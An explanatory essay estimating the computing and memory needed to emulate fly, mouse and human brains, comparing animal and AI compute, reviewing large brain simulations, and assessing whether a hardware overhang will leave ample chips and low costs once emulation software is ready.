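If AI systems already do what animals do with the same amount of computing, researchers may have little left to learn from animal brains. If AI systems need far more computing, animal brains probably use better methods. The table uses one set of rough estimates from 2022 to compare the operations a brain performs over its lifetime with those used to train an AI system. The figures for animals could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

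| Animal or AI system | Total operations |
|---|---|
| Honeybee | 10¹⁷ |
| AlexNet, which labels photographs | 5 × 10¹⁷ |
| AlphaGo, which plays Go | 5 × 10²⁰ |
| Cat | 2 × 10²¹ |
| VPT, which plays *Minecraft* | 5 × 10²² |
| GPT-3, which writes text | 3 × 10²³ |
| Human | 10²⁵ |

A mouse's lifetime computing would fall between a bee's and a cat's. AlexNet used about five times a bee's lifetime computing and could identify what was in a photograph, but it couldn't navigate or forage as a bee does. AlphaGo used less than a cat's lifetime computing and beat the best human Go players. Each program used all its computing for one kind of task, while an animal uses the same brain to see, move, feed and stay alive.

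A fairer test would give both the same task. Eleni Shor compared bees with machine-learning models at sorting images after seeing only a few examples, one of the hardest things bees can do. She found their performance and their use of computing "roughly comparable". Yet according to one summary of her comparison, the models used a thousand times less computing than the bees. The result depends heavily on how computing is counted. Only part of a bee's brain helps sort images, and that part also does other jobs, so it isn't obvious how much of its computing to compare with that of a model that only sorts images.

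*Of Mice and Machines* (2025) compared the behaviour of real mice and AI agents in the same kind of arena, where they had to reach a goal while avoiding a predator. A standard agent took 7.09 steps on average and never waited in 1,000 runs. The mice took 14.04 steps and were much more cautious. When the researchers changed the agent's training to penalise uncertain outcomes, it took 13.89 steps, and the overlap between the places it visited and those the mice visited rose from 20.9% to 86.1%. It still didn't hug the walls as mice do. The original agent could already solve the maze, so most of the difference lay in how it valued risk. Comparing speed alone would have favoured the original agent, even though a mouse that behaved the same way might not live long.

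A program can also do a mouse's task well without using a mouse's methods. In a 2025 contest called Mouse vs. AI, programs had to find their way to targets by sight, and a separate track judged how well they predicted activity in mouse brains. Pham and Dao (2026), in *Navigating Simply, Aligning Deeply*, describe their winning entries. A network with two layers for processing images scored 95.4% on the navigation track, while their best predictor of brain activity was a much deeper network with 17.8 million parameters. They therefore chose the less brain-like network for navigation, which is slight evidence against the idea that copying the brain is the best way to acquire its skills.

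Animals probably learn from much less experience than AI agents do. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2023) describes a virtual laboratory for testing AI agents on the kinds of puzzles psychologists give animals. After a million training steps each on a foraging task, two learning agents did clearly better than chance, and the better one did about as well as a simple program with hand-written rules. No animal took that test, but few mice would need a million steps to learn to find the food. But evolution had already prepared the mouse, and the table doesn't include its ancestors' computing.

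Language models have made such comparisons harder still. They surpassed people at some kinds of intellectual work before any robot could move through a cluttered garden as well as a mouse. The models learned from text that recorded the results of human thinking, whereas nobody has written down how a mouse moves its paws. AI has therefore not gained abilities in the order that animals did, and a system's failure at a mouse's tasks is weak evidence of how close it is to human-level intelligence. Engineers may still have much to learn from mice about movement, learning from few examples and saving energy, but human-level AI may not need to move like a mouse.

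## How much computing would each brain need?

To emulate a brain, a computer has to work out what every neuron and synapse is doing. A program that only has to match the brain's abilities can take any shortcut that works, so it may need thousands of times less computing. Published figures for "the computing power of the brain" are easy to confuse because some are for emulation and others are for matching abilities, but all are given in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), the usual measure of computing speed.

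### Counting the operations

A computer runs a brain model in small steps, typically of 0.1 milliseconds of simulated time. In the most straightforward scheme, it updates every neuron and every synapse at each step. To keep up with a living brain, it must perform

F = N × (a + s × b) × r

operations per second. Here N is the number of neurons, s is the average number of synapses per neuron, a and b are the operations it takes to update one neuron and one synapse, and r is the number of steps per second, in this case 10,000. The memory it needs is about

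M = N × s × m

where m is the number of bytes per synapse. The neurons take up memory too, but synapses outnumber them so heavily that one can ignore it.

Zanichelli and colleagues make estimates of this kind for two models. The simple one has integrate-and-fire neurons, like Shiu's fly model, and synapses whose effect rises and fades in a fixed way. The detailed one has neurons with five compartments each and uses the Hodgkin–Huxley equations to track the opening and closing of ion channels. Its synapses weaken or strengthen briefly with use. Neither model includes long-term plasticity, so neither could form lasting memories.

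An integrate-and-fire neuron takes about 4 operations per step. A simple synapse also takes about 4, because updating the two numbers that describe its response requires three multiplications and an addition. In the detailed model, each neuron takes about 345 operations and each synapse about 8. A human brain has roughly 170 trillion synapses, or about 2,000 per neuron, so the detailed model needs

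86 × 10⁹ × (345 + 2,000 × 8) × 10,000 ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.

Synapses account for 98% of this total, so using simple neurons would save almost nothing. Using simple synapses as well would only halve the total.

### Updating synapses only when a spike arrives

Most of that work is unnecessary. If a neuron fires once a second, its synapses have nothing new to do in 9,999 of the 10,000 steps. An event-driven program leaves each synapse alone until a spike arrives, then calculates in one go how far its state has faded since the last one. In the detailed model this takes about 100 operations instead of 8, but the program does it once per spike rather than 10,000 times a second. It still updates the neurons at every step, because Hodgkin–Huxley neurons change continuously and are hard to handle in any other way. The requirement becomes

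F = N × (a × r + s × f × e)

where f is the average firing rate and e is the number of operations for each spike that reaches a synapse. With one spike per second, the detailed human model needs about 3.1 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, some 45 times less than before.

The simple model saves more computation because its synapses all respond in the same way, which lets the program keep one running total of their effects for each neuron, as Shiu's model does. Each neuron then takes about 8 operations per step, and each arriving spike needs only a multiplication and an addition.

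| | Fly | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 140,000 | 70 million | 86 billion |
| Synapses | 50 million | 140 billion | 170 trillion |
| Simple model, all synapses updated at each step (FLOP/s) | 2.0 × 10¹² | 5.6 × 10¹⁵ | 6.8 × 10¹⁸ |
| Detailed model, all synapses updated at each step (FLOP/s) | 4.5 × 10¹² | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ |
| Simple model, event-driven (FLOP/s) | 1.1 × 10¹⁰ | 5.9 × 10¹² | 7.2 × 10¹⁵ |
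| Detailed model, event-driven (FLOP/s) | 4.9 × 10¹¹ | 2.6 × 10¹⁴ | 3.1 × 10¹⁷ |
| Memory at 16 bytes per synapse | 0.8 gigabytes | 2.2 terabytes | 2.7 petabytes |

Reliable synapse counts for a whole mouse brain are hard to find, so the table uses the human average of 2,000 per neuron. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) describes an early mouse-scale model of the cortex with 6,300 synapses per neuron. Using that number would make the mouse's memory requirement and its first two FLOP/s figures about three times as large. The firing rate matters less. Raising it to four spikes a second, the average in rodent cortex, would increase the event-driven total for the detailed human model by less than a fifth.

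Event-driven programs save less computing than the formula suggests, because they have to keep track of where and when each spike goes. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, this overhead could cancel the savings in large, densely connected networks whose neurons fire often. Some companies build chips for event-driven work. Intel's Hala Point system, which uses such chips, can hold 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses, close to the number of synapses assumed here for a mouse.

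### Why memory runs out before arithmetic

In the detailed model, a computer has to fetch about 16 bytes from memory to do 8 operations on a synapse. The H100, an AI chip that Nvidia released in 2022, can do about 67 trillion ordinary operations per second but fetch only about 3 trillion bytes per second. It therefore needs about 22 operations per byte to keep its arithmetic circuits busy, but the model requires only half an operation per byte. The circuits would be idle about 98% of the time because data couldn't reach them fast enough.

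A rough calculation from 2026 gives the number of H100s needed to run the detailed model of a human brain in real time. The table extends its method to the fly and the mouse.

| H100s needed for the detailed model | Fly | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| To do the arithmetic, all synapses updated at each step | under 1 | 170 | 210,000 |
| To read the synapses from memory, all updated at each step | 3 | 7,500 | 9 million |
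| To do the arithmetic, event-driven | under 1 | 4 | 4,700 |
| To read and write the synapses, event-driven | under 1 | 3 | 3,600 |
| To hold the synapses in memory, either way | under 1 | 28 | 34,000 |

If the program updates every synapse at each step, memory speed is the limit, even for a fly. The fly's data would fill only 1% of one chip's memory, but the chip couldn't read them fast enough. Reusing data already on the chip might cut the number of chips needed for a human brain tenfold, to 900,000. An event-driven program removes most of this memory traffic, so the limit becomes the memory needed to store the synapses. However, the table assumes that memory runs at full speed, and scattered reads usually reach only 10 to 30% of that. Reading and writing the human synapses could therefore take 12,000 to 36,000 chips, about as many as storing them.

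This imbalance has grown for decades. Peak processing speed has roughly tripled every two years, while memory bandwidth has grown 1.6-fold and the bandwidth of links between chips 1.4-fold. Over twenty years, these rates compound to about 59,000-fold for processing speed, 110-fold for memory bandwidth and 29-fold for link bandwidth. Memory capacity has also lagged. Zanichelli and colleagues compare Japan's Earth Simulator of 2004 with El Capitan, a recent American supercomputer that has about 42,400 times the processing power but only 540 times the memory. Anyone who predicts the date of a human brain emulation from processing speed alone will probably be too optimistic.

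Chips also have to exchange data about which neurons have fired. Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, found that the average message in their human-scale simulation was only 357 bytes long, while network links work efficiently only with packets of several kilobytes. Sent one at a time, such messages would use about 4% of a link's capacity. Their program bundles messages going the same way. Because a spike takes time to travel along an axon, the program can also send messages early, while the chips are still calculating. This improved the performance of the whole simulation by 59 to 262% compared with standard methods.

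Communication limits how fast an emulation could run, however many chips it had. For an emulation to run in real time, all its chips must finish their work and exchange spikes every 100 microseconds. If 20,000 chips shared a human brain, each would handle 4.3 million neurons, and the arithmetic alone would take about 11 microseconds per step. Such a system might reach five times the speed of a living brain but not ten. At a hundred times the speed of a living brain, each step would last one microsecond, about as long as a signal takes to make one hop across a fast supercomputer's network.

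### How 20,000 chips can be enough for simple or detailed neurons

Schons estimates that simulating a mouse brain would take about 20 GPUs (graphics chips) and a human brain 20,000, with the simplest possible neurons. The 2026 calculation gives 10,000 to 40,000 H100s for a human brain with detailed neurons. The two human-brain figures seem to conflict, since the detailed model needs about 40 times as many operations as the simple one, even when both are event-driven.

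They agree because both depend on memory. If each GPU holds 80 gigabytes, as an H100 does, Schons's figures work out to about 20 kilobytes per neuron, or 10 bytes for each of 2,000 synapses, which is close to the detailed model's 16 bytes. Simulating simpler neurons requires much less arithmetic, but the program still has to store nearly as much data for each synapse.

The 2026 calculation reaches its range in four steps:

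1. It adds long-term plasticity, which roughly doubles both the arithmetic, to 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, and the memory, to about 5 petabytes.
2. It makes the synapses event-driven, which cuts the arithmetic by a factor of 10 to 50 but leaves the memory as it was.
3. It stores most numbers in 16 bits instead of 32. This halves the time the arithmetic takes and reduces the memory to about 3.5 petabytes, which fills roughly 40,000 chips.
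4. It deletes the weakest synapses, which might bring the number down to 20,000 or even 10,000.

Nobody has tested the last step on a detailed brain model, and some of the deleted synapses might hold part of what the brain had learned. The third step is also uncertain, because learning may depend on changes too small for 16 bits to record. If the program kept the plasticity data at 32 bits, it would need about 4.5 petabytes, or 56,000 chips. The evidence therefore supports the upper end of the range better than the lower.

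Zanichelli and colleagues are more optimistic, concluding that a human emulation could run on clusters like xAI's Colossus, which then had 100,000 H100s and a theoretical speed of over 10²⁰ FLOP/s. But most of that speed comes from circuits designed to multiply large, dense tables of numbers, an operation AI models use constantly. According to the 2026 calculation, a brain model can't use these circuits because its connections are too sparse and irregular. Without them, Colossus would have reached about 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, half of what the detailed model needs if it updates every synapse at each step. An event-driven program could still run on it if the links between chips were fast enough.

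### The cost of more detail

Five compartments per neuron may be too few. Highly detailed models can have hundreds, and event-driven synapses don't reduce the computing each compartment needs. If each human neuron had 500 compartments, each needing the same amount of computing as before, the requirement would rise to about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, even with event-driven synapses.

In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom made separate estimates for their different levels of detail. At each finer level, a model tracks more things, stores more about each one, and may need shorter time steps. Their estimates for a human brain ranged from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ FLOP/s of computing and from 5 × 10¹⁵ to about 10²⁸ bits of storage. Fifteen H100s could do the arithmetic for the lowest computing estimate, but the highest would take about 15 million billion of them.

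Simulating every atom in a brain is not feasible. Atom-by-atom simulations of a single ion channel usually cover billionths of a second or less, and at most a few millionths, but channels often take milliseconds to open or close. Zanichelli and colleagues think it unrealistic to simulate even one neuron this way for long enough to be useful. They expect these simulations to supply measurements for simpler models instead.

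### Matching what a brain can do

Moravec's figure is far lower because he wasn't trying to copy neurons. He started with the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, which he assumed detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, which makes 10⁹ instructions per second. The brain is roughly 100,000 times the size of the retina, so he estimated 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the whole brain.

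Joe Carlsmith examined this and other methods in a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI research. He pointed out that the retina does more than Moravec assumed. It can anticipate motion, signal that something expected has failed to appear, and adjust to different light. Artificial networks that predict the firing of its output cells use perhaps 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. It also isn't clear how to scale up from the retina to the brain, because the brain exceeds it by a factor of a thousand to a million, depending on whether one compares mass, synapses, energy use or something else. Multiplying the networks' computing by these factors gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s for the brain. Carlsmith treats that as only weak evidence for a high figure, since the networks may use far more computing than the task requires.

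He relies most on counting the signals between neurons. A process inside a neuron matters to the brain's abilities only if it changes the signals the neuron sends, so a model can leave out processes that don't. With 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses and neurons firing 0.1 to 1 times per second, synapses receive between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ spikes each second. Allowing 1 to 100 operations per spike received gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Computing when each neuron fires takes a similar amount in total, at 100 to a million FLOP/s per neuron. He guesses that learning fits within the same range and that slower chemical signals add little.

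As a check, Carlsmith considered programs that recognise objects in photographs. One uses about 10⁹ operations per image, or 10¹⁰ a second at the speed people recognise things. His middle guesses, which he calls "very made-up", are that matching human performance would take 100 times as much computing, and that the task occupies 1% of the visual cortex, which has 1 to 10% of the brain's neurons. These figures imply 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for the whole brain.

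He also used the brain's energy consumption to look for an upper limit on the computing needed. Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, so the brain, which runs on about 20 watts, can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. He thinks 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough for any intellectual task a human brain can do, and he puts the chance of needing more than 10²¹ FLOP/s below 10%.

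Perhaps 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match a brain's abilities, while the detailed emulation needs 1.4 × 10¹⁹, or 14,000 times as much. Much of the difference comes from updating synapses at every step, and Carlsmith acknowledges that counting this way would raise his figure above 10¹⁷. Most of the rest comes from the detailed neurons, which take over three million FLOP/s each. The event-driven simple model, at 7 × 10¹⁵, falls within Carlsmith's range.

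Builders of an emulation can't use the lower figure until they know which details they can leave out. Carlsmith's figure also covers only the arithmetic of running the right software, assuming someone already has it. Training that software could take vastly more.

### What the largest simulations show

*Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known attempt to simulate a brain at human scale. The team, based mainly at Fudan University in Shanghai, ran 86 billion integrate-and-fire neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 GPUs. One simulated second took 65 seconds when the neurons fired 7 times a second on average, 79 seconds at 15, and 119 seconds at 30. The usually quoted speed, 1/120 of real time, is the slowest of the three. An earlier run on Japan's K computer had 1.86 billion neurons and took nearly 2,500 seconds per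 simulated second, according to *Digital Twin Brain*.

Memory was tight in the Fudan simulation. Each GPU had 16 gigabytes, which worked out to less than 5 bytes per synapse. The model has about 560 synapses per neuron, compared with about 2,000 in a human brain, and the team attributes the shortfall to limited memory access and communication. When the neurons fired more than four times as often, the running time less than doubled, so much of the time was probably spent on work that didn't depend on the number of spikes.

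The simulation shows much less about brains. The team based the wiring on MRI scans of one of the authors, in which each voxel of cortex corresponds to more than 800,000 neurons. The program then filled in the individual connections at random, following average patterns. Activity in the model had a correlation of 0.93 with the author's resting brain scans, but the team had adjusted the model to fit those scans. They made the adjustments on a version with 200 million neurons and found that larger versions gave highly consistent results. Since the results were so similar with 200 million neurons and 86 billion, the match doesn't show that the individual neurons are right. When the author rated pictures in the scanner, the average correlation between model and scans across the brain fell to 0.53.

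In September 2026, Feng and colleagues ran a larger simulation, with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, on 18,432 nodes of China's LineShine supercomputer. It sustained 2.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, about 1% of the nodes' theoretical maximum. To save memory, the team developed a way to avoid storing the synapses. Whenever a neuron fires, a random-number generator recreates its connections from the same starting number, so they are identical each time. In tests on a small part of the brain, this method and a more compact index together cut memory use to 22% of the original.

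An emulation couldn't save memory this way. The method works because the simulated wiring is random and never changes. A real brain's wiring would have to come from a scan, and no short formula can regenerate it. Synapses that learned would also need memory to store their changes. Human-scale simulations with random, fixed wiring may therefore lead people to underestimate how much memory an emulation needs.

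The most detailed large simulation is of a mouse's cortex. Kuriyama, Akira and colleagues ran it on Japan's Fugaku supercomputer (University of Electro-Communications, 2025). It has 9 million neurons, each with many compartments, and 26 billion synapses. Simulating one second of activity took no more than 32 seconds, according to GeekWire. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute, one of the project's leaders, told the site that simulations this detailed often run thousands of times slower than real time, even when much smaller.

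This run suggests that the five-compartment estimate may be low. Feng and colleagues report an estimated speed of 7.31 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, under 2% of Fugaku's theoretical peak. If the run held that speed for the 32 seconds it took to simulate one second, each neuron needed about 2.6 × 10¹⁰ operations per simulated second. That is roughly 100 times what a five-compartment neuron with the same number of synapses would need, even if the program updated every synapse at every step. At that rate, the roughly 17 billion neurons outside the human cerebellum would need about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Better software might reduce that a lot, and nobody knows whether an emulation needs so much detail.

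The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* describes the simulated mouse cortex as in a resting state. The simulation doesn't control a body or perform a task, and it leaves out plasticity and neuromodulators, according to *Fugaku Supercomputer Powers Detailed Mouse Brain Simulation*. The simulation shows that a computer can run a mouse's cortex in great detail, but not that the details are correct.

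Finding the correct details would take more computing than these figures include, because modellers have to run a simulation many times to fit it to data. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (Bossard, Bekri and Destexhe, 2026) cites a detailed model of one area of a rat's cortex that takes about six days on a large cluster to simulate ten minutes of activity. A thousand such runs, one after another, would take more than 16 years.

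## Will hardware be ample when the software is ready?

Computing has become cheaper for decades at rates that forecasters can extrapolate, but nobody can predict when researchers will discover how synapses learn. The argument for ample hardware starts from this difference. If computers become powerful enough for human-level AI before all the software is ready, hardware will keep improving while researchers look for the rest. By the time the program is finished, far more computing will be available than one copy can use.

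Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, began with an older argument from Moravec and others. On this argument, cheap computers will exceed the brain's processing power within several decades and the software will probably follow within another two, so human-level AI will probably exist before 2060. The second step is the weak one, because people can have a fast computer without knowing how to program it. Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, a summary of their conference talk, noted that computing capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970, and the number of people in computer science 20-fold, without a comparable gain in machine intelligence. He suspected that progress in AI depended on rare insights and on experiments that must be done in sequence. In such a field, 10,000 people working for one year probably can't match 1,000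 working for ten.

They concluded that the amount of spare hardware depends on what arrives last. If hardware arrives last, the first human-level AI will run on about the largest machine its builders can afford, leaving little for a second copy. If software arrives last, there will be a surplus of hardware, called a hardware overhang. Salamon (2011) added that the surplus could make the AI think much faster than a person. *Why we need friendly AI* (2014) describes copies spreading across the world's computers until they outnumber people. The definition in *Hardware overhang*, a page by the AI forecasting project AI Impacts, requires only that the computers' owners could divert them to the new software, so the computers can already be in use for other work.

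None of this shows that software will come last. Sandberg thought hardware might limit brain emulation, and that there would be a hardware overhang only if researchers got stuck on the neuroscience. Slow progress with worms and mice makes getting stuck look more likely now than it did in 2010.

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* discusses hardware overhang, in which ample hardware already exists when the software is ready. In *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's discussion of one chapter, a participant objected that if hardware is cheap and can partly replace good software, developers will already be using a lot of it before they reach human level. Another suggested that the right method might not work at all until it suddenly does, but added that this jump would need explaining. For brain emulation, the need for a scan explains it. Extra chips can't replace missing measurements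 of synapses, so nobody has a reason to buy chips for a human emulation before there is a brain scan to run on them. Any hardware already available at that point will therefore have been bought for other uses, which at present are mostly other kinds of AI.

### Enough for one copy, or for many

Ample hardware could mean enough to run one copy of the software, enough to run many, or hardware cheap enough for a copy to compete with a person doing the same work.

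The size of the world's stock of AI chips bears on the first two. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), from the AI research institute Epoch AI, estimates that chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, roughly triple the total a year earlier. Chips take time to install, so about 16 million were in use if the delay was three months, or 12 million if it was six.

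The table divides the 16 million chips by the number each emulation needs, and prices each emulation at $2 per chip per hour. The fly and mouse figures are for the detailed model without long-term plasticity. The last row assumes every human neuron outside the cerebellum takes as much arithmetic as a neuron in the Fugaku simulation of a mouse's cortex, and that the chips run at full speed.

| Emulation in real time | H100s needed | Copies on 16 million H100s | Cost per hour |
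|---|---|---|---|
| Fly | up to 3 | more than 5 million | up to $6 |
| Mouse | 28 | 570,000 | $56 |
| Human, lowest estimate | 10,000 | 1,600 | $20,000 |
| Human, central estimate | 20,000 | 800 | $40,000 |
| Human, highest estimate | 56,000 | 290 | $112,000 |
| Human, with Fugaku-level detail | 6 million | 2 | $12 million |

Enough chips already exist to emulate one human brain at the usual level of detail. Renting 20,000 of them for a year would cost about $350 million, more than twice the five-year budget of BRAIN CONNECTS. This assumes that 20,000 chips could run the emulation in real time, which nobody has shown. Even the Fudan team's much simpler model ran at least 65 times slower than real time.

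The world's AI chips could run 800 emulated researchers, enough for a large institute, but only if they were used for nothing else. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, probably the largest user among the leading developers, had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents in December 2025. That would be enough for 87 emulations at 20,000 chips each, or 31 at 56,000. According to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world total at the end of 2025, so a few companies would decide whether to divert the chips.

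The totals are uncertain, and they don't quite measure what an emulation needs. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* says that most of its estimates have a range of about a factor of two. It counts a chip in "H100-equivalents" by dividing the chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by an H100's, so a million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million H100s. But memory is the limit for an emulation, so a TPUv7 would do the work of 2.3 H100s only if it also had 2.3 times as much memory as an H100.

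Epoch AI expects the stock to double or triple again in 2026, which would be enough for 2,000 to 3,000 human emulations at the central estimate. Higher spending alone can't sustain such growth for long, because spending on AI chips and data centres is already close to $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of the world's economic output. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading developers use most of the world's chips, they could keep quadrupling their computing each year only if the industry more than doubled its spending every year.

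### Cheaper than a person

At the central estimate, an hour of human emulation costs $40,000. A senior professional might cost $200 an hour, so the emulation is 200 times as expensive. If the same chips could run it at five times the speed of a living brain, which is about their maximum, an hour's work would cost $8,000, still 40 times the professional's rate.

Closing a 200-fold gap takes log₂ 200, or about 7.6, halvings of the price. If computing per dollar grows by a fraction r each year, the time needed is

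T = log 200 / log(1 + r) years.

Epoch AI estimates that AI chips have improved by about 30% a year. AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017) gives a slow rate of improvement for computing hardware in general in recent years and a much faster one over the longer term.

| Improvement in computing per dollar | Time for the price to halve | Time to close a 200-fold gap |
|---|---|---|
| 30% a year | 2.6 years | 20 years |
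| Tenfold every 10 to 16 years | 3 to 5 years | 23 to 37 years |
| Tenfold every 4 years | 1.2 years | 9 years |

The most relevant rate is 30 per cent a year, because it is for AI chips. At that rate, a human emulation would match the professional's price in about 2046. If the emulation needed 56,000 chips, the date would be about 2050. With a fivefold speed-up on 20,000 chips, it would be about 2040.

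Earlier forecasts show how much depends on how fast computing prices fall. Grace (2015), in a post for AI Impacts, priced several estimates of the brain's computing power. Moravec's came to $3 an hour. The three levels of detail that Sandberg and Bostrom's workshop thought most plausible came to $100,000, $1 billion and $1 trillion an hour. She assumed that prices would fall tenfold every four years, which would bring the $100,000 estimate, for 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, down to $100 by 2027. In 2026 it would take about 15,000 H100s to do that much ordinary arithmetic, at a cost of $30,000 an hour. The price has fallen by about two-thirds in eleven years, whereas her rate implied a fall of more than 500-fold. The comparison is a little unfair, since H100s are built for a different kind of arithmetic and their rent includes electricity and the owner's profit, but the forecast was still far off.

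Chipmakers made computing much cheaper over those years, but mainly for the matrix arithmetic that AI models rely on and brain models can't use. An H100 does about 10¹⁵ of these operations per second, 15 times its speed on ordinary arithmetic.

Memory is a further problem for the forecasts. In 1998 Bostrom observed that computers had always had roughly one byte of memory for every operation they could do per second. He assumed this would continue and concluded that speed, not memory, would limit simulations of individual neurons. He correctly expected supercomputers to reach 10¹⁷ operations per second between 2015 and 2024, and Fugaku passed that mark in 2020. But an H100 has only one byte of memory for every 840 ordinary operations it can do per second. The number of chips needed for a human emulation now depends on memory, and 20 years is too short if memory gets cheaper more slowly than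 arithmetic does.

### Is hardware holding AI back?

Sandberg could reasonably say in 2010 that faster hardware had done little for AI in many fields, but the link has looked much stronger since. Epoch AI reports that the computing used to train leading language models has grown four- to fivefold a year, and it calls the growth of computing the key physical trend behind progress at the frontier. OpenAI's total computing rose about 17-fold in the two years to December 2025. More computing doesn't explain all of the progress, because algorithms also improved in those years and good results attracted money for more chips. But developers would have little reason to spend this much on hardware if they thought software was their only bottleneck.

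AI chips were in short supply in the spring of 2026. *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that the price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Most observers had expected it to fall as newer chips arrived. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September. When SemiAnalysis looked for 64 H100s or H200s, half the providers it asked had none left. Emulating a human brain would require more than 300 times as many, in one place and with fast links between them. Clusters of that size exist, but AI developers usually rent them on contracts of four or five years.

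The shortage extended beyond GPUs. SemiAnalysis estimates that contract prices for two common types of memory chip were heading for four to five times their level a year earlier, which made servers so expensive that some operators delayed or dropped new clusters. Prices also jumped for data-centre space and for gas turbines, which can generate power on site. At $2.35 per chip per hour, the human emulation would cost $47,000 an hour. A shortage like this may pass, and the long-run improvement in chips could then resume. But anyone who had planned a 2026 emulation on the assumption that prices would fall steadily would have budgeted far too little.

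SemiAnalysis attributes most of the new demand to people using AI, especially coding agents and programs that generate images and video. These prices therefore show that hardware limits how much people can use existing systems. They are weaker evidence that more hardware would help researchers find the methods that human-level AI still lacks. But chips that are serving users can't be used for experiments at the same time, and according to Epoch AI, OpenAI used about half of its computing in 2025 for research and training and the other half to serve its users.

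If hardware is the limit on AI, Sandberg's reasoning implies that the first human-level system will use most of the hardware its developer can afford, leaving no overhang, but this doesn't follow for AI that has to be trained.

### Training a system and running it

Training a language model takes far more computing than running one copy of it. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a page accompanying the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that if the bottleneck is the computing needed to build an AI, the hardware becomes available when training ends and can then run large numbers of fast copies. Hardware can therefore be ample as soon as the system is finished, even if it was scarce until then.

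A common rule of thumb shows how plentiful. Training takes about six operations per parameter (one of the model's adjustable numbers) for each token the model reads, a token being a word or part of one. Running the model takes about two operations per parameter for each token it writes. The computing that trains a model on D tokens could therefore write 3D tokens. If training takes t seconds and each copy writes v tokens per second, the same chips can run

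n = 3D / (t × v)

copies at once. The size of the model cancels out.

GPT-3 was trained on about 300 billion tokens. If training had taken 30 days, the same chips could then have run about 35,000 copies, each generating 10 tokens a second, roughly three times as fast as people talk. Chips that trained a model on 10 trillion tokens in 90 days could run nearly 400,000 copies at that speed. The actual numbers would be lower, because chips usually work less efficiently when generating text than when training. But a developer has more chips than it uses for any one training run. Epoch AI estimates that a million H100-equivalents could carry out dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at the same time.

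How developers use their chips today also suggests that running a model takes little compute. If OpenAI used half of its 1.7 million H100-equivalents to serve its roughly one billion users, each chip served more than a thousand people, though not all at once.

There are two good objections. The first is that when training ends, the developer will want the chips for its existing customers and its next model. But a system that could do a professional's work for a few dollars an hour would probably be worth more than most of those uses, so the developer would have good reason to divert chips to it. The second objection is more serious. Some systems do better when they write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. If the first human-level AI needed to write millions of tokens to match an hour of human work, the same chips could do the work of far fewer people, perhaps only a few hundred.

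The distinction helps emulation much less. A brain learns by running, so a model that learns the same way needs about as much hardware while learning as it does afterwards. A developer who trained a single enlarged mouse cortex on 20,000 chips would have enough hardware to run one copy. Fitting an emulation to data could leave the developer with more. Testing a thousand versions side by side would leave enough hardware for a thousand copies, but at the central estimate that would take 20 million chips, about as many as the industry had sold by the end of 2025. Modellers would more likely test a few versions at a time, or small pieces of the brain, and have little spare hardware when they finished.

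### How each case comes out

Computers have been powerful enough to emulate a fly brain for years, so the software will clearly be the last part to be ready. Running a laboratory of virtual flies would cost less per hour than employing one technician.

Hardware would probably be ample for a mouse emulation too. At $56 an hour, one mouse would cost about $490,000 a year to run, which a well-funded neuroscience project could afford today. If Schons is right that a convincing mouse emulation could exist in the 2030s, the price might by then be about $5 an hour. This would change if the emulation needed much more detail. If each neuron took as much arithmetic as on Fugaku, the mouse's cortex alone would need about 3,500 H100s at full speed, at $7,000 an hour, and real simulations run far below full speed. There might still be enough hardware for one mouse, but not for the many repeated runs that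 modellers would need to find their mistakes.

Human emulation is the hardest case to judge, because the answer depends on a date and a level of detail that nobody knows. Suppose that Schons's hope of a human emulation by the late 2040s comes true in 2048, and that computing per dollar improves by 30% a year until then, or about 320-fold in total. An emulation that needs 20,000 H100s today would then cost about $125 an hour, a little less than the professional. If the world still spent $1 trillion a year on computing, and spent all of it on emulations, it could run about 900,000 of them. That would pass all three tests, the last of them narrowly, although there would still be far fewer emulations than people. If an emulation needed 56,000 chips, it would cost $350 an hour, and at Fugaku's level of detail it would cost about $37,000. If the software arrived in 2038, ten years earlier, even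 the central estimate of 20,000 H100s would mean $1,700 an hour. The ample-hardware argument therefore works for human emulation only if neuroscience advances slowly and an emulation needs fairly little detail.

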